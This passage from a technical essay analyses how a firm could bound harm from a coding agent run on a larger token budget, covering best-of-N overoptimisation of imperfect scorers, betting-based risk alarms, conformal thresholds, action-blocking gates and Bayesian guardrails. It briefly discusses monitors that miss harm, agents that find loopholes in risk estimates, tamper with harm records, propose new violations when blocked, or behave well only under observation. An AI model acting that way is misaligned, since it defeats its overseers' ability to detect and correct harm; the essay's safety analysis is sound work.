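| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is smallest near N = (2C/ε)^(2/3), which is about 160 draws here. With 10,000 draws, the bound no longer guarantees anything. Halving the scorer's error would move the minimum to about 250 draws and lower the sum there to 0.12.

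Huang and colleagues prove that the second term, which makes the bound turn upwards, reflects real regret rather than a loose bound. For any N above a small constant, they construct a model and scorer for which the regret is at least about √(N × ε²), ignoring logarithms, even though good answers are common. Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent of answers are worth 0.1 less than the rest, but the scorer rates them slightly higher. Its mean squared error is then about 0.0001, so ε is about 0.01. With 100 draws, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of these worse answers appears and is selected.

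Even with the ideal N, the worst-case regret of best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε. The ideal N also differs between prompts, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know in practice.

### Separating caution from compute

In best-of-N, N controls both how many answers the system examines and how far it moves from the base distribution. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the two. N sets the number of draws, and a second parameter, β, sets the degree of caution.

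1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find a threshold λ such that the amounts by which answers exceed it, counting answers below it as zero, average exactly β.
3. Give each answer a weight equal to its excess over λ divided by β. Answers below λ get a weight of zero.
4. Draw fresh answers one at a time. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could earn, and return the first one accepted.
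5. If N draws pass without an acceptance, return one further draw, whatever its score.

Suppose the base model gives four answers equally often, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. The threshold is 0.5, because the top two answers exceed it by 0.1 and 0.3, which averages to β over all four answers. Dividing these excesses by β gives weights of 1 and 3. A perfect score would have a weight of 5, so the algorithm accepts the two answers with probabilities of 20 and 60 per cent. It returns the answer scored 0.8 about three-quarters of the time and the one scored 0.6 about a quarter. Best-of-N with many draws would return the top-scored answer almost every time, which is a mistake if the scorer has overrated it.

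The weights are density ratios, and the threshold keeps them from growing without limit. Among all distributions of answers, the one that the algorithm aims for gives the highest average score after a penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence from the base distribution (which Huang and colleagues define with a factor of one half). Once N exceeds roughly 1/β times a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most a constant times

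√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

N does not appear in this expression, so the guarantee is the same for 10,000 draws as for 10 million. The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal and matches the best rate any method can achieve. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this β is about 0.003 and the sum is 0.095, half the lowest value in the table. Setting β three times too high or too low would raise the sum to about 0.14. However, the user may not know C or ε and would then have to find a reasonable β by trial.

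Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and four scorers. Best-of-N used 8,192 draws. The figures are gains in accuracy over single answers from the same model.

| Scorer (parameters) | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
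| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest scorer, 8,192 draws gave worse answers than one draw, and the cautious method avoided this loss. With the two best scorers, the methods were about equal. The comparison somewhat favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues report its best β but did not tune N for best-of-N. They also expected only a small gap on these problems, where every answer is either right or wrong. In that case the first term of the best-of-N bound falls exponentially with N, so a moderate N is enough and the scorer's errors are less likely to affect the result.

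### What "scaling-monotonic" promises

Huang and colleagues call their algorithm *scaling-monotonic*, but a footnote explains that its performance may still fall as N grows. The algorithm can lose any initial advantage over the bound, but it cannot drop below the bound. Under a guarantee of 0.095, for example, regret could rise from 0.05 at 5,000 draws to 0.09 at 50,000. The firm therefore could not treat a good result at one N as a floor for larger ones. It could rely only on the theorem's bound, which may be much lower than the quality it saw in tests.

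*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a method as scaling-monotonic if, with the prompt and the coverage held fixed, its regret stays below any chosen level once N is large enough and the scorer accurate enough. This definition has the same gap, because it never compares regret at different values of N. It still excludes best-of-N, whose regret can become large for any imperfect scorer if N keeps growing. It also excludes majority voting, which can settle on a common wrong answer even when a perfect scorer is available to weight the votes.

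Di and colleagues' own method combines the two by discarding answers that appear rarely among the N draws, then returning the highest-scoring answer that remains. This prevents it from choosing a rare answer whose score is far too high. They prove that the method is scaling-monotonic for problems with a unique correct answer. It suits mathematics, where many attempts end in the same number, but is less suited to coding agents, because two runs would hardly ever produce identical programs.

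### The cost of caution

A cautious rule can also make too little use of a good scorer. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the right amount of caution depends on how many answers score close to the maximum. They describe this with a number κ, defined so that the share of answers scoring within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). The share within 0.1 of the maximum is 1 per cent when κ is 0.5 and 32 per cent when κ is 2.

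A cautious system may pass over the few excellent answers when high scores are rare, but when high scores are common, picking the highest mostly selects for the scorer's errors. Hsu and colleagues therefore estimate κ for each prompt from the top scores among the draws, then choose a rule between aggressive and cautious weighting. They tested this on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, with up to 1,024 draws. Best-of-N eventually got worse, and InferenceTimePessimism stayed stable but stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached higher peaks and did not later decline.

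These results are evidence that caution reduces performance, but they may not show by how much. In the formula that Hsu and colleagues analyse for cautious selection, an answer's weight rises at most in proportion to its score, so an answer scoring 0.9 gets at most 1.5 times the weight of one scoring 0.6. The threshold in the original algorithm can favour the higher-scoring answer far more strongly when β is small. The adaptive rule also lacks a guarantee for large N like the one for InferenceTimePessimism. Hsu and colleagues describe their method of setting the degree of caution from κ as a heuristic, and warn that the estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws.

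The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of the methods. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a system by its *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats one from a reference model, and judge the scorer by how often it ranks a pair of answers wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, and the method based on the chi-squared penalty can be arbitrarily worse than a new variant they propose. Best-of-N still gets worse when N is too large, but the guarantee for their variant does not weaken as N grows.

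Win rate is a natural measure for a chatbot, since people often judge chatbots by comparing answers. It is a poor measure for the firm's agent because it counts an answer that loses narrowly the same as one that deletes the customer database. Sriraman and Block also show that a scorer that ranks pairs almost perfectly does not guarantee high average quality.

### A floor on average quality

The firm could use these results if it split 50 million tokens across fifty separate runs, each on its own copy of the program, and then selected one. All the evidence it needs would come from runs of the tested length. Reviewers would grade a random sample of single runs, and the firm would estimate ε by comparing their grades with the scorer's. That estimate would apply to any number of draws.

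The chi-squared inequality gives a number that a certificate can use, which the theorems cannot do because they leave their constants unspecified. If selection makes no run more than W times as likely as before, the scorer's average error on the selected runs is at most √W × ε. With W = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1. If the selected runs have an average score of 0.9, which the firm can measure without reviewers, their average true quality is then at least 0.8.

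ε is hard to measure. An ε of 0.01 could come entirely from the scorer overrating one run in 10,000 by a full point. Reviewers who graded 3,000 runs would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no such run. Even if they found no scoring errors, the rule of three would still allow errors of a full point in up to 0.1 per cent of runs. ε could then be as high as 0.032, which would lower the floor from 0.8 to about 0.58. Selection among many runs is also most likely to exploit rare, large errors.

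### Better on average and more harmful

Average quality can rise while the risk of harm also rises. Suppose quality is 1 for a working fix and 0 for anything else. With one run, the agent fixes 70 per cent of bugs and does harm in 0.1 per cent of cases. With selection among many runs, it fixes 90 per cent and does harm in 1 per cent. Average quality rises from 0.7 to 0.9, which is consistent with any theorem about monotone performance, but harm becomes ten times as common.

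The firm could instead define quality as 1 for a harmless run and 0 for a harmful one, so that a limit on regret becomes a limit on harm. Nearly all base runs are harmless, so C is close to 1, and with the best β the guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism is about 3ε, ignoring constants. But to bring that guarantee below 0.1 per cent, the scorer could misjudge no more than about one base run in 9 million. The firm's original tests already give a limit of 0.1 per cent for a single run without selection.

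With enough draws, InferenceTimePessimism makes no answer more than about 1/β + 1 times as likely as under the base distribution, however much further N grows. This limits harm, but in this example no single β gives the firm a good guarantee on both harm and quality. With β = 0.1, harm would be at most about 1.1 per cent. However, with C = 10 for ordinary quality, the term β × C would be 1, and the guarantee on quality would be empty. The β that gives the best guarantee on quality, 0.003, allows an answer to become more than 300 times as likely, and harm could reach about 32 per cent.

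### Runs that cannot be taken back

None of these theorems covers an agent that acts in the world over a long run. They assume that the system draws complete answers independently from one distribution and can discard all but one without consequences. Later extensions stay within this setting. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), for example, adds random noise for privacy and proves a bound for a single response to a single prompt. The bound has the same three terms, plus others for the noise.

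Fifty runs on separate copies fit these assumptions, but they would not help with the tasks that led the firm to consider a higher cap. If no run of 1 million tokens can finish a task, the correct fix has zero probability under the base distribution. C is then infinite, and the bounds guarantee nothing for any N.

In a single long run, the agent could imitate the monotone learners by saving its best version of the program and replacing it only when a check finds that a new version is better. This would guard against a failure that McFadyen and colleagues saw on medical questions, where models found good answers and then overwrote them with worse ones. But the check could be wrong in any comparison. If it approved a worse version 0.1 per cent of the time, 5,000 independent checks of worse versions would have a 99 per cent chance of approving at least one.

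Saving the best version protects only the program, since an agent that has emailed a password to a stranger cannot undo that by restoring a file. As with limits on turns, raising a cap that the agent cannot see never lowers the probability of harm. The probability stays the same only if the tokens after the first million add no risk, which is what the firm was hoping to establish.

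## Monitoring the system while it runs on the larger budget

The firm could also raise the cap to 50 million tokens without a certificate and monitor the agent while it works. A monitor can raise an alarm when harm becomes more common, adjust a threshold as results arrive, or block individual actions before they take effect. Only blocking can prevent a particular harmful act, because an alarm comes after harm has already happened and an adjusted threshold controls only a long-run average.

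### Detecting a rise in risk

Suppose the firm wants an alarm if more than 0.1 per cent of runs do harm, and it runs an ordinary statistical test on each week's results. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 per cent, even if the agent never changes. Farran points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps applying it to an endless stream. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a rolling test of a kind common in industry raised false alarms on 75 per cent of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67 per cent of those from another.

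Tests based on betting avoid this problem. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a monitor that bets against the claim that risk is at most ε. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is 1 if the run did harm and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier runs. If the claim is true, the bets make no money on average. Ville's inequality then gives the monitor at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. If the alarm goes off at 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent over the system's whole life, however often anyone looks. The runs don't have to be independent or come from one distribution.

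With ε at 0.1 per cent and λ at 9, each harmful run multiplies the wealth by about 10 and each clean run reduces it by 0.9 per cent. Two harmful runs among the first 179 would set off the alarm.

If the true risk is 1 per cent, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.0141 per run. At that rate it reaches 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20, in about 213 runs, and the firm should expect about two harmful runs in that time. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that no test with the same limit on false alarms can have a shorter average delay than this. This test takes somewhat longer, between 213 and 377 runs on average, because the last harmful run usually carries the wealth well past 20.

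| Risk before | Risk after | Minimum average delay (runs) | Harmful runs expected meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 213 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 7,700 | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 214,000 | 2 |

If the rate of harmful runs rises tenfold, about two harmful runs occur before the alarm, however rare they were to begin with. That may be acceptable if a harmful run breaks a build, but not if it destroys a customer's only copy of a database.

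These delays assume that the risk is already higher when the test starts. After 1,000 runs at 0.1 per cent, one of them harmful, the wealth would have fallen to about 0.001. If the risk then rose to 1 per cent, the alarm would take at least 690 runs on average, about seven of them harmful. Timans and colleagues also find that later changes take longer to detect. They suggest using only recent observations, which shortens the delay but can cause more false alarms. The firm knows when it is raising the cap, so it can simply start a new test that day.

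### What the alarm needs to see

The betting test requires the outcome of every run. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, an AI judge missed 44 per cent of harmful runs. If such a judge supplies the outcomes, a risk of 1 per cent looks like 0.56 per cent. The minimum delay then rises from 213 runs to about 590, and the expected number of harmful runs during that delay rises from two to six. The judge can also change over time. *Who Drifted* uses a separate stream of "anchor" cases to find out whether the system or its judge has changed.

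Some monitors do not need outcome data. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes one that uses the model's own uncertainty and is designed for models that keep changing in use. The firm could try something similar, but it would need evidence that uncertainty still correlates with harm in runs of 50 million tokens.

A detector that responds to any change would not help either, because longer runs differ from the old ones in obvious and mostly harmless ways that would set it off immediately. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes harmful from harmless changes in systems whose outcomes arrive late, and recommends methods that respond only to changes that make performance worse. One such rule, which *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) credits to Podkopaev and Ramdas, raises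 an alarm when a lower limit on the average risk in use exceeds the upper limit from testing plus a chosen tolerance. The firm could use its old certificate as the upper limit. The chance of a false alarm is then at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two limits.

### Adjusting a threshold as results arrive

Split conformal calibration sets an error margin once, from old cases. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust it after every case. Let α be the target miss rate and α_t the miss rate that the method requests at step t. After each case,

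α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if not, and γ is a step size. For the firm's program that predicts review times, take a target of 10 per cent and their step size of 0.005. Each miss lowers the requested rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval. Each success raises it by 0.05 points.

Whatever the data, the average miss rate over T cases differs from the target by at most

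(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

If α_t starts at 10 per cent, the gap between the target and actual miss rates is at most 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. This bound holds because α_t stays within a narrow range. If α_t falls below zero, the method returns an infinitely wide interval, which cannot miss, so α_t rises again. For a similar reason, it cannot rise far above 1. The total change in α_t is γ times the accumulated gap between target and actual misses, so that gap must stay small too.

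Gibbs and Candès tried the method on daily stock prices, predicting how much each price would move. For Fannie Mae, the adaptive setting kept the miss rate close to the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed setting did not. They show four stocks on which the fixed setting clearly failed, and report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve they examined.

But the guarantee gives no information about any particular case. A program that returned an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would have a miss rate of exactly 10 per cent, even though every empty interval would miss.

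Tight control of the average can make individual predictions worse. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study what happens when the data are i.i.d. and no adjustment is necessary. With a perfectly calibrated method and a target of 10 per cent, the number of misses in a million cases has a standard deviation of 300. The bound of Gibbs and Candès allows a deviation of only 181, so their method has to widen or narrow some intervals just to balance the count. Gui and colleagues prove that an algorithm can keep the average within the allowed gap from the target on any data, and still match split conformal prediction on i.i.d. data, if and only if that gap shrinks no faster than 1/√T.

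*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but they bound coverage only if we also assume that coverage changes smoothly with the setting. For rare harms, even the long-run guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With a target of 0.1 per cent and the same step size, the long-run bound comes within 0.1 percentage points of the target only after about 200,000 cases. The method also relies on misses to adjust the threshold, so the firm would have to let some harm happen.

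### Thresholds on a power grid

Operators of an electricity network need to know whether losing any one line would overload another. Simulating every possible loss takes too long, so they use a quick estimate to decide which cases to skip. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, used past data to set a threshold on this estimate, meant to ensure that at most 15 per cent of skipped cases would cause an overload. When load on the networks increased, the figure rose to between 50 and 86 per cent on two of the three test networks. The threshold remained valid on the third.

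Adaptive conformal inference did not solve the problem, and the miss rate on the largest network stayed near 50 per cent. Under heavy load, the quick estimate predicted no overload for 97 per cent of a group of cases that would all have caused one. The proof by Gibbs and Candès relies on there being a setting at which misses stop. But if the cases that score as safest are dangerous, any threshold that skips them will keep producing misses.

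Manoharan's remedy is to check real outcomes in each period of operation:

1. Choose a random sample of cases, regardless of their scores, and simulate them fully.
2. Start with the strictest threshold, which skips the fewest cases. Using the sampled cases that it would skip, compute an upper confidence limit on the share that cause an overload.
3. If the limit is at most 15 per cent, try the next threshold. Stop at the first that fails and keep the last that passed.
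4. Simulate every case above that threshold and skip the remaining ones.

With 90 per cent confidence, at most 15 per cent of the cases below the threshold would cause an overload, however bad the quick estimate is. A bad estimate only leads to more simulation. In the main tests, the method avoided 29 to 75 per cent of the simulations, and at most 1.2 per cent of the cases it skipped would have caused an overload. In another test, where a cost-minimising program replaced the usual way of running the network, the method could avoid only 16 per cent of the simulations.

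The guarantee is valid because the sample comes from the conditions in which the system operates. For the firm, this would mean reviewing a random sample of the 50-million-token runs, which amounts to testing at the larger budget during use. Fifteen clean cases are enough to support a limit of 15 per cent with 90 per cent confidence, but the firm's limit of 0.1 per cent still requires about 3,000.

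The grid operator can check a line failure in a simulator before it happens. The firm can likewise check changes in a copy of a program before they take effect, but it can't do this for an email that the agent has already sent. The guarantee also concerns only the share of skipped cases that are dangerous, so any individual skipped case may be dangerous.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

To prevent a particular act, the firm needs a gate, a monitor that inspects each proposed action and can block it. A gate enforces a rule exactly if it blocks every violation without interfering with runs that obey the rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) finds that this is possible if and only if a violation happens at a definite point that the gate can recognise from the actions so far. For example, a gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient by keeping a running total and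 blocking any transfer that would take the total over the limit.

A gate cannot enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. The confirmation might still come however long the gate waits, so the agent never breaks the rule at a definite point. The gate cannot reverse a completed payment, and blocking a payment would interfere with runs that would have confirmed it. A different kind of monitor could enforce the rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrived.

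Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a related result in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence of actions breaks the rule. A list of forbidden commands meets this condition, provided the monitor sees every command and can stop it. A rule about what code will do when run may not, because no algorithm can determine this for all programs. A gate can stop the coding agent from deleting a database, but if the agent writes a fix that deletes records when a customer uses it next month, the harm lies in the content of the fix. The firm would need another monitor on the customer's program to block that deletion. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem does not limit a monitor's average accuracy, so an imperfect one may still be good enough.

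Exact enforcement does not depend on a sample or a distribution. A gate that blocks every command to delete the customer database works as well at 50 million tokens as at 1 million. However, a longer run gives the agent more chances to cause the same loss through an action the rule does not cover. The firm could allow only a fixed list of actions, but this might also block the new approaches it raised the cap to get.

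### Imperfect monitors and long runs

Many useful rules need judgement. For example, a gate that stops an agent from emailing personal data to strangers has to recognise personal data, and it will sometimes fail. If each action has a probability of at most δ of being harmful and getting past the gate, the expected number of misses over K actions is at most Kδ. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proves the same bound for agents that might exceed a spending limit. If δ is one in 100,000, the agent's 100 steps in a million tokens give at most 0.001 expected misses. Its 5,000 steps in 50 million tokens give at most 0.05, or an average of one miss every 20 runs.

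Ray shows how to set a target for the whole run. If a run has H steps and the acceptable chance of harm is δ, the gate may miss at most δ/H of harmful actions. The firm can calibrate the gate to this limit with conformal risk control, using known harmful actions. For a 5 per cent chance of harm per run, the gate may miss at most 0.05 per cent of harmful actions in a 100-step run and 0.001 per cent in a 5,000-step run. Even if the gate caught every example, conformal risk control would require about 2,000 harmful examples for the shorter runs and 100,000 for the longer ones. Calibrating on whole runs would remove the division by H, but the firm would need examples of full-length runs.

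With too few calibration examples, blocking everything may be the only way to meet the target miss rate for harmful instructions. Ray compared 23 AI judges on 35 harmful instructions and 97 harmless ones, using half for calibration each time. At a target of 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything, because the formula requires at least 19 harmful examples for calibration and half of 35 is fewer than that. At a target of 10 per cent, one of the better judges missed 1 per cent of harmful instructions but blocked 78 per cent of harmless ones.

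All of this assumes that harmful actions in use are exchangeable with the harmful examples used for calibration. If the firm calibrates its gate on runs of 1 million tokens, the gate's miss rate, like the agent's own certificate, is certified only for the tested budget. It may not hold for actions the agent takes after its fiftieth summary, or for a break-in that takes 8 million tokens. Ray also proves that calibration on ordinary cases does not by itself cover deliberate attempts to mislead the gate.

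Adding a gate can also change the agent's behaviour. Ray gives an example of two agents that behave identically without a gate. When a gate blocks them, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. The firm cannot tell which kind of agent it has from records of runs without the gate.

In an experiment with 949 episodes per condition, a strict gate reduced successful attacks on an agent from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent. It also blocked 78 per cent of the agent's tool calls, and task completion fell from 25 to 18 per cent. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was present. Ray takes this as evidence that blocking changes what an agent does next. The firm should therefore test the agent and the gate together at the larger budget.

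### Bounding the probability of harm in each context

A miss rate is an average over many actions, so the firm cannot use it to judge how dangerous a particular action is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose bounding the probability of harm for each action in its context, just before the agent takes it. Their guardrail gives each of a set of theories about the world a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

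The guardrail ranks theories by current weight and keeps a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose three theories have weights of 70, 25 and 5 per cent and give probabilities of 0.1, 10 and 40 per cent that a deletion will cause harm. With α at 10 per cent, the guardrail drops the last theory and the bound is 10 per cent. With α at 1 per cent, it keeps all three and the bound is 40 per cent. The weighted average of all three predictions is 4.6 per cent.

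Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every moment and in every context. The proof resembles that of the betting alarm. The reciprocal of the true theory's weight behaves like the wealth of a gambler who cannot expect to gain, so the probability that the weight ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ. As long as the weight stays above that level, the true theory remains in the plausible set.

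This theorem does not assume i.i.d. data, so it could still hold when a larger budget changes the agent's behaviour. But it assumes that the true theory is in the collection and has a positive prior weight. The firm would not know that weight. If the weight were one in a million and δ were 5 per cent, α would have to be below one in 20 million. A very unlikely theory could then block a harmless action.

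Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game in which an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. A low α prevented nearly all explosions but blocked almost every action, while a high α allowed frequent explosions. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that simply averaged the theories' predictions. In this game, the guardrail based on the proof was not clearly both safer and more useful than the simpler one.

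Exact Bayesian calculations are usually too slow, and approximations introduce errors that the theorem does not cover. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to make sure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate, which is Garrabrant's problem of relative scale.

The guardrail also needs reliable records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts only *recorded* harm fit the data equally well. But if α is small enough, both theories are likely to stay in the plausible set until the records first fail. In that case, the guardrail could block tampering with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

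Even when the risk of each action is limited, the total risk grows with the number of actions. A threshold of 0.001 per cent per action would allow a total risk of up to about 5 per cent over 5,000 steps.

Later work has focused on whether the guardrail itself would be honest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a "Scientist AI", which predicts outcomes without pursuing goals, to check the actions of other AI systems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a way to train such a predictor without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. They prove that the probability of obtaining a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others, and C is the largest factor by which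 training can increase this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The paper argues that R and C should be small but does not measure either for a real system. Its result does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or deliberately misleading questions, and does not establish that the training data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. The result may therefore give the firm a reason to think a guardrail would not deceive it, but not a reason to think the guardrail's predictions would be accurate for runs of 50 million tokens.

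### When monitoring is enough

Monitoring can replace a certificate for failures that are visible, frequent enough to learn from, and reversible. When builds break, for example, the firm finds out within minutes, sees enough cases to detect a change in how often they happen, and can restore the previous version. If the larger cap made broken builds ten times as common, it would be acceptable for a few more to happen before the firm noticed.

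An alarm would come too late for a leaked password, so the firm would need a gate on outgoing messages that almost never fails. If such a leak happens once in a million runs, the firm may have no earlier cases to calibrate the gate with.

The firm can make some failures reversible by having the agent work on copies, keeping deleted records for 30 days and holding emails until someone approves them. These measures take time and storage, and they help only if someone notices the failure before the copy or the record is gone.

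These checks do not help with a security flaw that looks like an ordinary fix. Reviewers would mark the run as clean, every clean run would make the alarm less sensitive, and the gate would permit all the edits. To find such a flaw before someone exploits it, the firm would need evidence that does not depend on recognising a bad output, such as the signs of unusual activity inside the model that mechanistic anomaly detection looks for.

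## Deriving behaviour from the model's internal mechanism

The agent's weights and software determine what it would do on any occasion, including those no test run has covered. If the firm could work out the agent's behaviour from them, it would not need to have seen a run of 50 million tokens, or to recognise a security flaw in a finished fix. Srivastava's lower bound would not apply either, because it covers only evaluators who rely on outputs. Programmers often work out what ordinary software will do from its code, but the methods for doing this with neural networks so far work only on networks much smaller or simpler than the firm's agent.

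### Properties that every step preserves

Suppose the firm also has an ordinary program that clears old files from its servers. The program copies each file to an archive before deleting it, and it never deletes anything from the archive. The statement "every file the program has deleted is in the archive" is true at the start, when the program has deleted nothing. If each instruction keeps the statement true whenever it was true before, it remains true however many instructions the program runs. Computer scientists call such a statement an *invariant*.

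This proof is based on the instructions instead of a sample of runs, so it has no tested budget. But it has to cover every state where the invariant holds, including states no test has reached. It also relies on assumptions about the world outside the program, such as that nobody else empties the archive.

The argument extends to steps that involve chance. Let η be the highest probability, over all states in which the invariant holds, that a single step breaks it. By the union bound, the probability that the invariant breaks within T steps is at most Tη. This bound grows with the length of the run, as it did for a gate's misses. To keep it below 0.1 per cent over 5,000 steps, η must be less than one in 5 million.

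The firm's tests cannot supply η, because η has to hold in every state and the tests bound only the average risk per step over the states that the agent reached in its first million tokens.

Proving anything about a single step of the agent is also hard. Each step passes text through billions of weights, and nobody knows how to express "the agent has retained the instruction not to touch the customer database" as a formula about those weights. A gate avoids this difficulty by imposing a rule from outside the model.

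### When short inputs settle long ones

*Length generalisation* is the ability of a model trained on short inputs to work on longer ones. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask how long the training inputs must be to guarantee that the learned rule is right at every length. Their idealised learner receives the correct answer for every possible input up to some length, then picks the simplest rule that fits them all.

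One positive result concerns finite automata, machines that read one symbol at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and answer yes or no at the end. If the true rule needs n states, the inputs of length up to 2n − 2 are enough to distinguish it from any other rule that needs at most n states.

1. The learner picks the simplest rule that fits, so its automaton also has at most n states. The two automata have at most 2n states between them.
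2. Put two states in the same group if no further input of up to k symbols would lead to different answers from them. With k = 0 there are at most two groups, the "yes" states and the "no" states.
3. Each time k rises by one, either some group splits or nothing changes. Once nothing changes, no longer input can split a group either.
4. There can be at most 2n groups, so the splitting stops by k = 2n − 2. If the two automata agree on every input up to that length, they agree on all inputs.

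For a rule with 10 states, inputs of up to 18 symbols are enough. If each symbol is 0 or 1, there are about 524,000 such inputs. Chen and colleagues also prove limits for some simple functions related to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Their main negative result concerns context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as the brackets in a program. For these grammars, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the grammar's size. If one could, comparing any two grammars up to that length would show whether they describe the same language, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this.

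The positive result has no practical use for the coding agent. If the agent can hold 130,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, its text alone has about 10^650,000 possible states. The theorem would then require training inputs far longer than any run. Real training also uses only a small sample of inputs and is not guaranteed to find the simplest rule that fits them.

### Compact proofs about small networks

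An analyst can also try to prove a limit on a trained network's errors directly from its weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it guaranteed.

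The simplest proof tries every input. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give about 17 million inputs, which is manageable, but twenty give more than 10^36. A compact proof covers many inputs at once by using knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more accurate understanding led to tighter guarantees.

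Small errors with no apparent pattern were a major obstacle, because a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all have the same sign. If 1,000 terms could each be wrong by 0.01, the proof must allow for a total error of 10. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total would typically be about 0.3.

### Mechanistic estimates

An analyst who accepts an estimate instead of a proof can assume that such errors are independent unless there is a known reason they are not. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a research programme based on estimates of this kind. ARC calls an estimate of a network's average behaviour *mechanistic* if it is deduced from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but its working rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

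Suppose a network reads 20 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0. An analyst then tries 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by the roughly one million possible inputs, or about 0.0001, because each test changes the estimate only for the input tested. If the network always outputs 1, there should be a reason in its structure, and the mechanistic estimate changes once someone supplies that reason.

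This rule would be far too cautious for most purposes, but it keeps a mechanistic analysis from making the mistake that concerns the firm, which is treating 3,000 clean runs as evidence about the rest of a long run. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, also applies the rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons are active together on 100 samples, the analyst may not assume that they usually are. Otherwise, a model that behaves well only under observation could mislead the analyst through one of its parts.

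Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, so the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling whole runs would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about a million samples each, or 3 million in total.

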